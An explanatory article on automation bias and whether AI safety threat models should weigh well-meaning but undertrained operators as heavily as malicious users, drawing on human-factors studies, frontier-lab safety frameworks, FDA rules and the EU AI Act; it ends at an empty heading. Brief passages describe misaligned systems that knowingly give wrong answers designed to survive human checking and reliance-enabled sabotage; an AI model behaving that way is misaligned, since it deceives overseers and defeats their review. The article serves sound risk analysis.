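# Harm from Curious or Undertrained Operators of AI Decision-Support Tools

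## What the tools do and how people misjudge them

An AI decision-support tool is software that gives a recommendation, ranking or assessment to a person who makes the decision. Hospitals use such tools to read scans and check prescriptions, banks to score borrowers, police forces to suggest suspects and armies to suggest targets. The software is sometimes wrong, and people often accept its mistakes, usually without wishing anyone harm. Psychologists and engineers have studied this for more than forty years, at first mostly in cockpits and control rooms. Developers and regulators decide which defences to build using a threat model, a description of who or what could cause harm and how. The open dispute is whether that model should give well-meaning people who misjudge a tool as much weight as people who set out to misuse one.

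### From a wrong category to a late diagnosis

In one hypothetical case, a radiologist reads a screening mammogram that contains a small tumour, but the software rates it category 2 on the standard BI-RADS scale. Category 2 means a benign finding, while category 4 means a suspicious one that calls for a biopsy. The radiologist notices something faint near the edge, glances at the 2, and signs the report. The clinic tells the patient that all is well. She returns at her next routine appointment, a year or two later, with a larger tumour and a worse prognosis.

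Many people could have caught this. The maker could have tested the software on images from that make of scanner and found that it performed poorly on them. The hospital could have run it alongside its radiologists for a few months before showing anyone its output. The screen could have displayed how uncertain the category was. The radiologist could have chosen a category before looking at the suggested one, and a second reader, working without the software, could have disagreed. Once the letter has gone out, the error will be caught in time only if the patient or her doctor feels a lump and refuses to wait.

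The case is invented, but research has documented its central step. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one of those studies, wrong suggested categories cut the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists from 82% to 46%.

The radiologist's signature makes this decision support. An autonomous system acts on its own output, as an insulin pump does when it changes a dose without asking anyone. With decision support, a person can reject the output before it takes effect. But if that person has only five seconds per case, or no information except the recommendation, the decision is in practice automatic.

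### Naive, curious and malicious users

The radiologist is a naive operator, someone who is competent at their own job and wishes no harm but does not understand the tool's limits. Even a senior professional can be one. *Deciding with the machine*, a 2026 article on nursing, describes another, a novice on a hospital ward who puts off reporting a patient's slow decline because "the system did not flag anything". Safety engineers call this a use error, meaning an action or failure to act by a well-meaning user that leads to a result neither the maker nor the user intended.

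Curious use is trying a tool on tasks or inputs that nobody tested or authorised it for, without meaning harm. Suppose a doctor has software for adult chest X-rays and runs a child's X-ray through it out of curiosity. The danger is that the result may look normal. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* points out that a normally reliable system may keep making confident predictions about inputs unlike its training data, and that a busy clinician may then stop considering alternatives. Romeo and Conti describe a 2024 experiment in which people carried trust over from one AI system to the next, and did so much less with human colleagues. Good experience with one tool therefore probably feels like a sound reason to trust another, even though it is poor evidence that the second tool is reliable.

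A malicious user wants the bad result or something that requires it. One example is a clinic owner who alters scans until the software returns a diagnosis that an insurer will pay for.

Real cases fall on a spectrum between innocence and malice. A radiologist who was never told about the weak scanner has made an honest mistake. One who received the warning but never read it is negligent, because they should have known. One who read and remembers the warning, but accepts the category anyway to clear the afternoon's list, is reckless, because they knowingly took the risk. All three click the same button, so their actions look the same in a log of clicks. An on-screen warning would help the first radiologist and might help the second, but it wouldn't inform the third, who already knows the risk.

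### Automation bias, overtrust and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output with less checking than its reliability warrants. It produces commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong advice, as the radiologist did when signing off a benign category. It also produces omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, as the novice on the ward did.

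The idea came out of process control and aviation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate a job because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the same operator to watch for the machine's failures. Vigilance research had already shown that even highly motivated people cannot spend more than about half an hour watching a display on which little happens. Bainbridge added that operators who are made to keep a log to hold their attention can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The problem is deeper when a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough for the task. The person monitoring it then has no standard by which to overrule it, and Bainbridge called that job impossible.

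In a 1992 flight-simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. In 1996 Mosier and Linda Skitka gave the definition of automation bias that researchers still use, and which *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes. They defined it as using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut.

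Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), sorted problems between people and automation into misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and the term does not imply malice. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who must work with it, which can cause both misuse and disuse.

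Disuse is close to what researchers now call algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a tool's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both overreliance and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. False alarms are a common cause of such rejection, and they are hard to avoid when the condition is rare. Suppose 5 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, and an alert catches all 5 but also goes off for 5% of those without it. That makes about 50 false alerts for 5 true ones, so a nurse who has learned to dismiss the alerts is usually right.

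The goal is therefore calibrated reliance, which means following a tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If operators trusted tools less across the board, they would follow less bad advice but also reject more good advice.

### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

Overtrust means believing a tool is more reliable than it is. It is one cause of automation bias, but automation bias can also occur without it, since a tired person may skip a check on a tool they do not especially trust. Jovchevski and colleagues build on this difference to distinguish weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, the operator follows the tool without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach. In the strong form, the operator has paid attention to that evidence and follows the tool anyway.

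Their example of the strong form is a study in which 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the pathologists dropped their own assessment for a contradictory one from the software. This improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times. In another experiment, participants played a game about trusting a stranger. Among those who had judged from the stranger's record that the stranger was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

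One can object that this is often just sensible deference. A pathologist who is unsure, and who knows that the software is usually right, does well to follow it and will sometimes be wrong as a result. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that calibration depends on how good the tool actually is, whatever the user's confidence. They imagine a loan officer who defers to a scoring system about a gig worker despite knowing that it learned from data with too few gig workers. That reply works for the loan officer, who had a specific reason for doubt, but less well for the pathologists. Counting their spoiled estimates as bias judges each decision by how it turned out, when even a perfectly calibrated person would have some spoiled estimates.

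The paper's moral argument rests on the same distinction. Weak automation bias is plausibly negligence, a failure to take the care the situation called for. The paper objects to strong automation bias for different reasons, because it can lead people to act against their own assessment, it can wear down their sense of being entitled to decide, and it defeats the duty to exercise human judgement where the stakes are high. The paper allows that deference may be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at something they cannot verify. The distinction also matters for designing safeguards, since a prompt to look at the evidence can help someone who has not looked but offers little to someone who has looked and believes the machine.

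Jovchevski and colleagues also count an error as automation bias only if the operator had contrary evidence that a competent person in that role could have recognised and had a reasonable chance to use. They apply this test to Lavender, software that the Israel Defense Forces used to produce lists of potential targets in Gaza, which analysts reportedly approved in seconds. They argue that, to the extent that the analysts had no reasonable time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths are due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than automation bias. Classifying every bad approval as "operator error" in a threat model will therefore mean blaming some operators for their managers' decisions.

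### Why people stop checking

A radiologist can accept the tool's category with one click, but forming an independent view takes minutes of concentration. Psychologists have long held that people save mental effort when they can, and effort seems to matter here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work or when they held a more favourable view of AI.

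The software's record adds to the temptation to skip checks. If the last two hundred categories were right, checking the next one feels like wasted time, and usually is. Bainbridge observed that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Some checks also take more effort than others. A pilot can verify an altitude by glancing at an instrument, but verifying a benign reading means rereading the whole mammogram, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

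Time pressure makes overreliance worse. One experiment in Romeo and Conti's review found that the AI's suggestion influenced people more when they had less time for their final decision. Among the pathologists, deadlines made the errors from wrongful switching larger but not more frequent. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency, the failure to monitor an automated task, occurs when manual tasks compete for the operator's attention.

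Responsibility is the mechanism with the weakest evidence. The radiologist may feel that the software, the hospital that bought it and the second reader share the decision, so nobody in particular has to be careful. But in *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based personnel selection, stressing participants' responsibility for the decision did not significantly change how thoroughly they checked. Sharing responsibility with a tool can also lead people to defer to it without trusting it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers in which many did not think risk-assessment software particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk.

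### Why a more reliable tool can let more errors through

The number of bad decisions a tool causes is roughly the number of errors it makes multiplied by the share of those errors that the person using it misses. Improving the tool reduces its errors but tends to raise the share that people miss. Suppose a tool errs in 10 cases out of 100, and a radiologist who has learned to be wary catches 6 of the errors and misses 4. A better version errs in only 5 cases, but the radiologist has stopped checking and misses all 5.

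These numbers are made up to show that this outcome is possible. Halving a tool's error rate leaves patients worse off only if the share of errors that go unnoticed more than doubles, which is impossible where people already miss most of them. More often, there are probably fewer bad decisions in total, but the person catches a smaller share of the remaining errors. That still weakens the case for counting human review as a safeguard, since it helps least when the tool is most accurate. Deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after relying on a tool, weakens the case further. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training the people who watch them.

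### Multitasking and the difficulty of checking

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the evidence and found automation bias in single tasks, although most human-factors researchers had long thought it appeared only when people did several tasks at once. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and checking the tool was complicated. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the bias is associated more with the mental load of a decision than with multitasking itself. They warned that few of the studies reported whether the effect was statistically significant against a control group.

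A careful experiment by Lyell, Coiera and other colleagues the same year did not support the theory. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 senior medical students prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Some cases contained 6 pieces of relevant information and others 17, and in some the experimenters interrupted the student with a dose calculation. Neither the extra information nor the interruptions affected automation bias. This may be because checking stayed easy, with a standard drug reference always a click away. Performance also had little room to get worse, because about four in five students missed the dangerous prescription even in the simplest cases when the software failed to flag it.

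### How experiments measure reliance

The prescribing study used the most common method, in which experimenters plant wrong advice and count how many people follow it. Each of the nine cases contained one medicine that the patient should not have, and in one case the mistake was potentially lethal. Each student worked through three cases with correct alerts, three with no alerts, and three in which the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead. The experimenters told students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference.

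| Software | Cases in which students missed the dangerous medicine | Cases in which students left out a safe medicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Wrong alerts raised the share of dangers that students missed by about 70 percentage points compared with correct alerts. Compared with no alerts, the increase was only 29 points, because students working without alerts already missed half of the dangers. The 29-point increase isolates automation bias, while the 70-point increase shows how much worse detection gets when the software fails at a hospital that already depends on it.

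A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs both. On these figures, students with the software would miss fewer dangers overall than students without it, as long as the software flagged more than about 41% of the dangers. That calculation ignores the safe medicines left out and assumes people would treat a much worse tool the same way, which they probably would not.

Other experiments ask people for an answer before and after they see the advice. Researchers then count how often people switch, or compute the weight of advice, which is how far a person's answer moved divided by how far the first answer was from the advice. A pathologist who first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees the software's 40% and settles on 35% has moved 15 of a possible 20 points, so the weight is 0.75. This method measures influence directly but can also change it, because making people commit to an answer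 first is a way of reducing overreliance, known to designers as cognitive forcing. *Check the box!* instead measured how much people checked, by recording time spent, clicks and pages visited. Asking people how much they trust a tool is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Radiologists in one study that Romeo and Conti reviewed rated AI advice as lower in quality but still relied on it.

Experiments with seeded errors may understate how often people miss a given error in practice. The prescribing software was wrong in half of the cases where it was switched on, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the students had more chances to grow suspicious than a doctor who sees one failure a month. These experiments also don't measure how often such errors arise.

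Whether a threat model should give these operators as much weight as malicious users depends on how often they make errors in real work, how much training and better design reduce those errors, and how severe the errors can be.

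## The case for putting malicious users first

Most people who rank malicious users above naive operators work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and are thinking about catastrophes. In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a clear version of the argument in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They ask how a developer can prevent severe harm, meaning incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity. They sort the routes to such harm into four areas, partly by who has bad intent, because stopping a hostile person takes different defences from stopping a hostile machine.

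Misuse occurs when a user deliberately has an AI system cause harm against the developer's wishes, for example by helping a hacker attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A mistake occurs when the system causes harm without knowing it would. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line that needs maintenance and cause a blackout. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

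Shah and colleagues work on misuse and misalignment and set aside mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily supply. Mistakes involve no adversary, so standard safety engineering, such as testing, should work on them. It has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, they argue, and should do the same for AI mistakes. They concede that such harm is rare partly because of how they define it, since severe harm is "a very high bar". They also list four defences against AI mistakes: making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, verifying their actions with a protective "shield", and releasing them in stages.

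### From the AI's mistakes to the operator's

In this scheme, mistakes are errors made by the AI. Software that rates a malignant tumour as benign fits this category, or nearly does. Shah and colleagues count only outputs that directly cause harm, and the rating harms nobody until the radiologist signs the report. The radiologist's decision to accept the rating does not fit neatly into any of the four areas.

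Even so, much of the argument applies here, because Shah and colleagues start from the record of human mistakes and extend it to machines. If engineering can contain the mistakes of pilots and reactor operators, it can presumably contain those of radiologists.

But people who rely on the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Two radiologists reading unaided will often miss different tumours, which is why a second reader helps. If both defer to the same software, they will tend to miss the same ones. Making the system more capable is also a less dependable defence against these mistakes, because people check a reliable tool less.

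Overtrust also matters for misalignment, a risk that Shah and colleagues do prioritise. Their example is a system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong, but that stand up to human scrutiny. The person checking those answers is in much the same position as the radiologist, so methods that help one might help the other.

### An adversary searches and adapts

A defence that stops accidents can be useless against someone who wants to get past it. Lin, Sun and Shroff illustrate this in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if the results don't match, he knows that something changed on the way. Eve, who wants to deceive Bob, alters the message and recalculates the checksum to fit. To stop her, Alice needs a code that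 depends on a secret key.

Adversaries can also search for failures. Suppose a tool gives a dangerously wrong answer to one input in 10,000. A radiologist who submits one scan almost certainly won't trigger a failure, but an attacker who tries 30,000 independent variations has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Thirty thousand radiologists submitting one scan each are just as likely to trigger one, and a popular tool will process far more scans than that, but the radiologists won't know when it happens. The attacker can recognise the failure, repeat it and choose the victim.

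Developers plan for determined attackers. Shah and colleagues recommend giving red teams, the testers who play the attacker, extra advantages such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than they do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declines in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to guarantee that it will always meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons, because it faces "continually adaptive attackers".

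But well-meaning people also adapt to safeguards. Nurses learn to dismiss alerts, and the operators Bainbridge described filled in their logs without noticing the numbers. Their behaviour is easier to predict than an attacker's because they are trying to save effort rather than cause damage. Still, a warning that works at first may stop working within a year.

### Rare attacks could outweigh everything else

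Harm is heavy-tailed when a few extreme events account for much of the total, as they do with pandemics. The number of past incidents is then a bad guide to the danger. Suppose an attack that would kill ten million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, but twenty years of records would have a 98% chance of containing no such attack.

Deliberate attacks are plausibly more likely than accidents to cause extreme harm, because an attacker can choose the target, method and moment that do the most damage. Developers' definitions of severe harm reflect this concern. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI set the bar that high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their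 size. The framework adds that new risks may call for significant safeguards even against harms that have never happened.

The argument depends heavily on the probability. If the chance in the invented example were 1 in 100,000, the expected toll would fall to 100 deaths a year, and twenty years without an incident could not show which probability was right. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, point out that it is often unclear whether people concerned about malicious use misjudge its likelihood and severity. They propose asking whether a system can do the harmful thing, how well it does it, and whether people use it that way.

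All three questions are hard to answer. A red team that fails to draw out a dangerous ability may not have found the right prompt, and people who misuse systems usually hide it, so researchers could underestimate the threat. They could also overestimate it if they assume that someone will attempt any misuse that a test shows is possible.

The argument also assumes that operator error very rarely causes extreme harm. That is reasonable for reading a mammogram, where one error harms one patient. It is less obvious for a commander approving a list of targets, so we don't yet know how severe operator error can get.

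### Ordinary errors leave a record

A hospital that misses a tumour can find out why and change its procedures. Learning from failures is acceptable only if everyone can survive the first few. Shah and colleagues limit their paper to severe risks because nobody can wait for such harms to happen before choosing defences, though they add that other risks matter too. OpenAI similarly reserves its closest tracking for harms that people would feel immediately or could not feasibly remedy.

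This works only if somebody recognises the error. A plane crash is obvious, but in the mammogram case the tumour turns up much later, perhaps at another clinic, and the file does not show that the radiologist deferred to the software. Omission errors are even harder to trace because there was no alert to look up afterwards. The argument is therefore much stronger for quick, obvious failures than for slow ones.

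### Other institutions already supervise operators

Doctors can lose their licences, patients can sue hospitals, and regulators review diagnostic software before it goes on sale. Police officers answer to courts and soldiers to military law. A model's developer cannot see how the model is used in a clinic and would add little to these safeguards.

Developers control the defences against misuse. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. It makes sense for developers to concentrate on harms that only they can prevent.

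This is probably the most persuasive of the four arguments as advice to developers. But it shows only that someone else should deal with operator error, not that operator error matters less. Whoever does deal with it may also check the wrong thing. A medical licence shows that a radiologist can read a mammogram, but not that they know which scanners the software handles badly, so professional licensing will usually let naive operators through.

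### What the developers' safety frameworks track

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do if a model has them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in early December. OpenAI publishes two such documents, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It wrote the second to meet legal requirements in places such as California and the European Union.

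Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google added tracked tiers below its red lines for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CBRN and cybersecurity under the heading of misuse.

| Framework | Main risks tracked | Closest it comes to well-meaning users |
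| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | AI systems that people rely on heavily, as possible saboteurs |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | No category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | CBRN "accidents" as well as attacks |
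| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN; cybersecurity; manipulation; misalignment | No category among these |

None of these categories covers overreliance by well-meaning users. Anthropic mentions reliance, but its concern is that a system people depend on has more opportunity for sabotage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions "novice" actors, but the term refers to people with basic technical training whom a model might help to make a biological or chemical weapon.

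OpenAI's published criteria suggest that the omission follows from the design. A capability belongs in a tracked category only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Overtrust in diagnostic software is plausible, but it is harder to measure by testing the model because it depends on the user. Its severity depends on whether one adds up thousands of separate errors. It mostly fails the last two tests. "Net new" means that the outcome was impossible with the tools of about 2021, but pilots were already following bad automated advice in 1992. A hospital can also withdraw faulty software, though that comes too late for some patients.

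Safeguards against malicious users will not necessarily catch naive operators. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, and exempts some trusted users from them. The vetting for these exemptions is meant to keep out people who might build a weapon. An honest doctor who overestimates a model would pass it easily, and a request to interpret a scan contains nothing for the classifiers to detect.

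Recent events have led developers to focus more on catastrophic risks. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. A developer with such a model has good reason to worry about attackers first.

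These companies address some harms outside the frameworks. Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and OpenAI notes that its safety measures also address many less severe risks. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, credits the frameworks with serving as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

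### Whether the record of aviation and nuclear power carries over

Aviation and nuclear power offer the obvious support for Shah and colleagues' premise, since people in both industries make mistakes every day but disasters are rare. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work recommending that the AI field learn from both industries, which often treat accidents and attacks as separate problems.

Most of the pilots in Mosier's simulator followed bad advice, so the safety of flying does not show that trained operators resist it. Passengers are safe largely because of the protections around the pilot, including a second pilot, independent instruments, repeated training, and investigators who reconstruct each crash. The industry built these protections because it took operator error seriously. Its record is good evidence that engineering can contain such errors, but a poor reason for everyone to leave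 them out of their threat models.

Aviation and nuclear power also have licensed operators, and their equipment stays much the same for years. An airline pilot qualifies on a particular type of aircraft, and a reactor operator on a particular plant. By contrast, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could release better models more often than ever, and that its evaluations had to keep pace.

Frequent updates leave little time to learn from errors. Suppose hospitals run 5,000 scans a day through a tool with a dangerous flaw that affects one scan in 10,000. In six months the flaw will affect about 90 patients. If staff recognise and report 5% of those cases, the maker will have four or five reports by the time a new version replaces the tool, perhaps with different flaws. Radiologists who had learned where the old version was weak would have to start again. Unlike aircraft repairs, though, an update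 can correct a known flaw in every hospital overnight.

Licensing is a bigger difference, because nobody needs a licence to ask a general-purpose chatbot about a drug dose or to sort job applicants with it. The comparison with aviation works best for an approved diagnostic tool that rarely changes and that trained staff use for its approved purpose. It works worst for general-purpose models, which change often and which anyone can try on almost any task. These are the models that the frontier safety frameworks govern.

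## The case for giving well-meaning operators equal weight

The testing organisation ETS used voice-recognition software to look for cheating among immigrants who took its English test to qualify for British visas. The software searched for the same voice on several recordings, a sign that one person was taking the test for others. Two reviewers had to agree before ETS declared a flagged result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, which should have made anyone doubt it. The reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and called the rest questionable. The British government cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, thinks automation bias probably influenced the reviewers, though it is unclear whether they had any training in comparing voices.

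As far as anyone knows, the reviewers meant no harm. Reviewing the recordings was their job, so they didn't have to break into anything. A filter that screens users for bad intent would not have stopped them. Their decisions also had official authority, so the government acted on them. An outsider who wanted the same result would have had to forge thousands of test results and get the government to believe them.

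### Many small harms against a few large ones

Well-meaning operators also far outnumber attackers. Suppose 100,000 clinicians use a diagnostic tool, ten of them maliciously, and each of the others accepts one seriously wrong recommendation a year. That makes almost 100,000 errors a year. To harm as many patients, each malicious user would have to harm about 10,000.

The main objection is that rare harms can be more severe than common ones, since one biological attack could kill more people than decades of misread scans. But enough small harms can add up to a large one. If one in ten of the clinicians' errors were fatal, they would cause 10,000 deaths a year, the same as the expected toll of the rare attack imagined earlier.

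This comparison overstates the case for giving operators equal weight in one respect. Clinicians also make fatal errors without the tool, and the tool presumably prevents some of them. Only a net increase in deaths should count against the tool, and a good tool may cause none. A biological attack has no such offsetting benefit. Measuring the harm from operators therefore requires comparing decisions made with and without the tool, which reports of individual incidents rarely allow.

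### How medical-device rules separate error from abuse

Makers of medical devices already have to plan for well-meaning users. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices. Its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) narrows the basic idea of a use error by requiring that the unintended result cause harm or be able to, and that a device failure not be its only cause.

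The same guidance defines abnormal use as intentional violation, recklessness or sabotage that the maker could not reasonably prevent through interface design. FDA revised the wording in August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, the new definition covers any conscious departure from normal use that the maker could not reasonably do more to prevent through the interface. The international usability standard, IEC 62366, has a similar category. Medtec China notes that the standard's definition was much broader than FDA's 2016 version, and that both let makers exclude abnormal use from usability testing.

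This is nearly the opposite of the frontier safety frameworks, which track attackers and have no category for well-meaning users. FDA deals with hacking separately, under its cybersecurity rules.

Under FDA's definitions, a deliberate act is abnormal use only if reasonable design could not have controlled it. A doctor who runs a child's X-ray through software for adults does so deliberately, but the software could read the patient's age from the file and reject the image. The maker therefore can't dismiss the case as abnormal use. The case also falls under FDA's list of use-related hazards, which includes inappropriate uses that the maker anticipated and could have made safer. Under these rules, curious use is mostly the maker's problem, and so is a shortcut that a tired radiologist takes because the screen makes it easy.

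FDA can also write the operator's training into the definition of a product. In a March order, FDA (2026) defined a class of skin-lesion software as devices for use "by physicians trained in the diagnosis and management of skin cancer", so use by a doctor without that training falls outside the definition.

Standard risk analysis combines a harm's probability with its severity. FDA considers severity the better guide for use errors, because their probability is very hard to determine and many of them come to light only when people try the device. AI developers use similar reasoning to prepare for attacks that have never happened, but their threshold for severity can be far higher. FDA asks for action if an error could seriously harm a single patient, while OpenAI counts harm as severe only when it reaches thousands of people. FDA's rule supports analysing operator error before anyone knows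 how common it is, but it doesn't imply that a missed tumour is as serious as a pandemic.

### A use-error analysis of sepsis software

Software that predicts sepsis is a good example because FDA specifies that such devices should not be the sole determining factor in assessing a patient. The table below uses invented entries to fill in a template that two FDA staff members, Fiala and Maiorana (2026), present in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*.

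| Step | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Task | A nurse decides whether to call a doctor to a patient who seems slightly worse |
| Possible use error | The nurse sees no alert and waits |
| Hazardous situation | A patient with sepsis goes without treatment |
| Possible harm | Organ failure or death |
| Severity | Highest level on the maker's scale |
| Critical task | Yes, because an error could cause serious harm |
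| Controls | The screen shows "not assessed" when blood results are missing; it prompts for routine checks whatever the score; the instructions warn that no alert does not rule out sepsis |
| Test with real users | Nurses work a simulated shift in which the software misses one patient with sepsis |

The warning in the instructions is the weakest control, since it works only if the nurse has read it and remembers it at the bedside. The "not assessed" label appears when the nurse is deciding what to do. In the test, the maker would watch whether each nurse calls a doctor and then ask those who waited why. If several thought an empty alert column meant a clean result, the maker would change the screen and test again.

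A test like this finds common errors much more reliably than rare ones. With 15 nurses, it has a 79% chance of revealing a mistake that one nurse in ten would make, but only a 14% chance of revealing one that one in a hundred would make. A simulated shift also can't reproduce months of good experience with the software, which is a large part of why people stop checking.

FDA does not ask to see such tests for every device. Under guidance that took effect in August 2026, a maker can leave out the results if it can justify doing so, for example because the interface is simple and has a long record of safe use. That seems reasonable for the disposable blood lancet that Fiala and Maiorana describe. It is less reassuring in another of their examples, where a maker changes the detection algorithm in software that finds lesions in the gut but leaves the screen as it was. The maker then needs to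 send only a short justification and summary, with no new test on users. But people check a tool less as it becomes more reliable, so a better algorithm can change what doctors do even when the screen stays the same.

### What the EU AI Act asks of makers and employers

Under product-safety law, makers have long been expected to allow for some misuse. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair should hold a person standing on it. The EU AI Act of 2024 applies the same idea to software. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, which need not be malicious, as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or predictable interaction with other systems.

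Most of the Act's duties concerning operators apply to high-risk systems, which include many tools for policing, border control and hiring, and AI in many medical devices. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the Act with this year's amendments marked. The Act calls an organisation that uses a system its "deployer".

| Article | Who must act | What it asks | When it applies |
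| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, AI literacy | Makers and deployers | Support staff in learning about AI | Now |
| 9, risk management | Makers | Assess risks from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 13, instructions | Makers | Tell deployers about known and foreseeable risks, including those from misuse | Same dates |
| 14, human oversight | Makers | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output | Same dates |
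| 26, deployers' duties | Deployers | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Same dates |

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, and it specifically mentions systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers. But it only requires makers to help people stay aware of the bias, not to show that people resist it. A maker might argue that a paragraph in the manual meets that requirement.

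The article is stricter about software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing and border control where they consider it disproportionate. But a second reviewer adds little if both reviewers trust the same software. ETS also required two reviewers to agree, and its reviewers still invalidated thousands of tests.

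In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. The original Article 4 told makers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change. They also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, due to start in August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices.

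In December 2026 the weakened literacy duty is therefore the only one in the table that applies, and many existing tools will be exempt from the other duties for longer. A system already on the market when a duty takes effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the maker can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For medical devices and some other products, the European Commission may also limit the duties in Articles 9, 13 and 14 where other product law protects people at least as well. It may not limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital will still have to assign competent people to oversee its tools.

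The Act shows that European lawmakers regard operator error as something makers and employers should prevent. Most of the duties are not yet in force, so it provides no evidence yet on whether such rules reduce harm.

### What incident counts can establish

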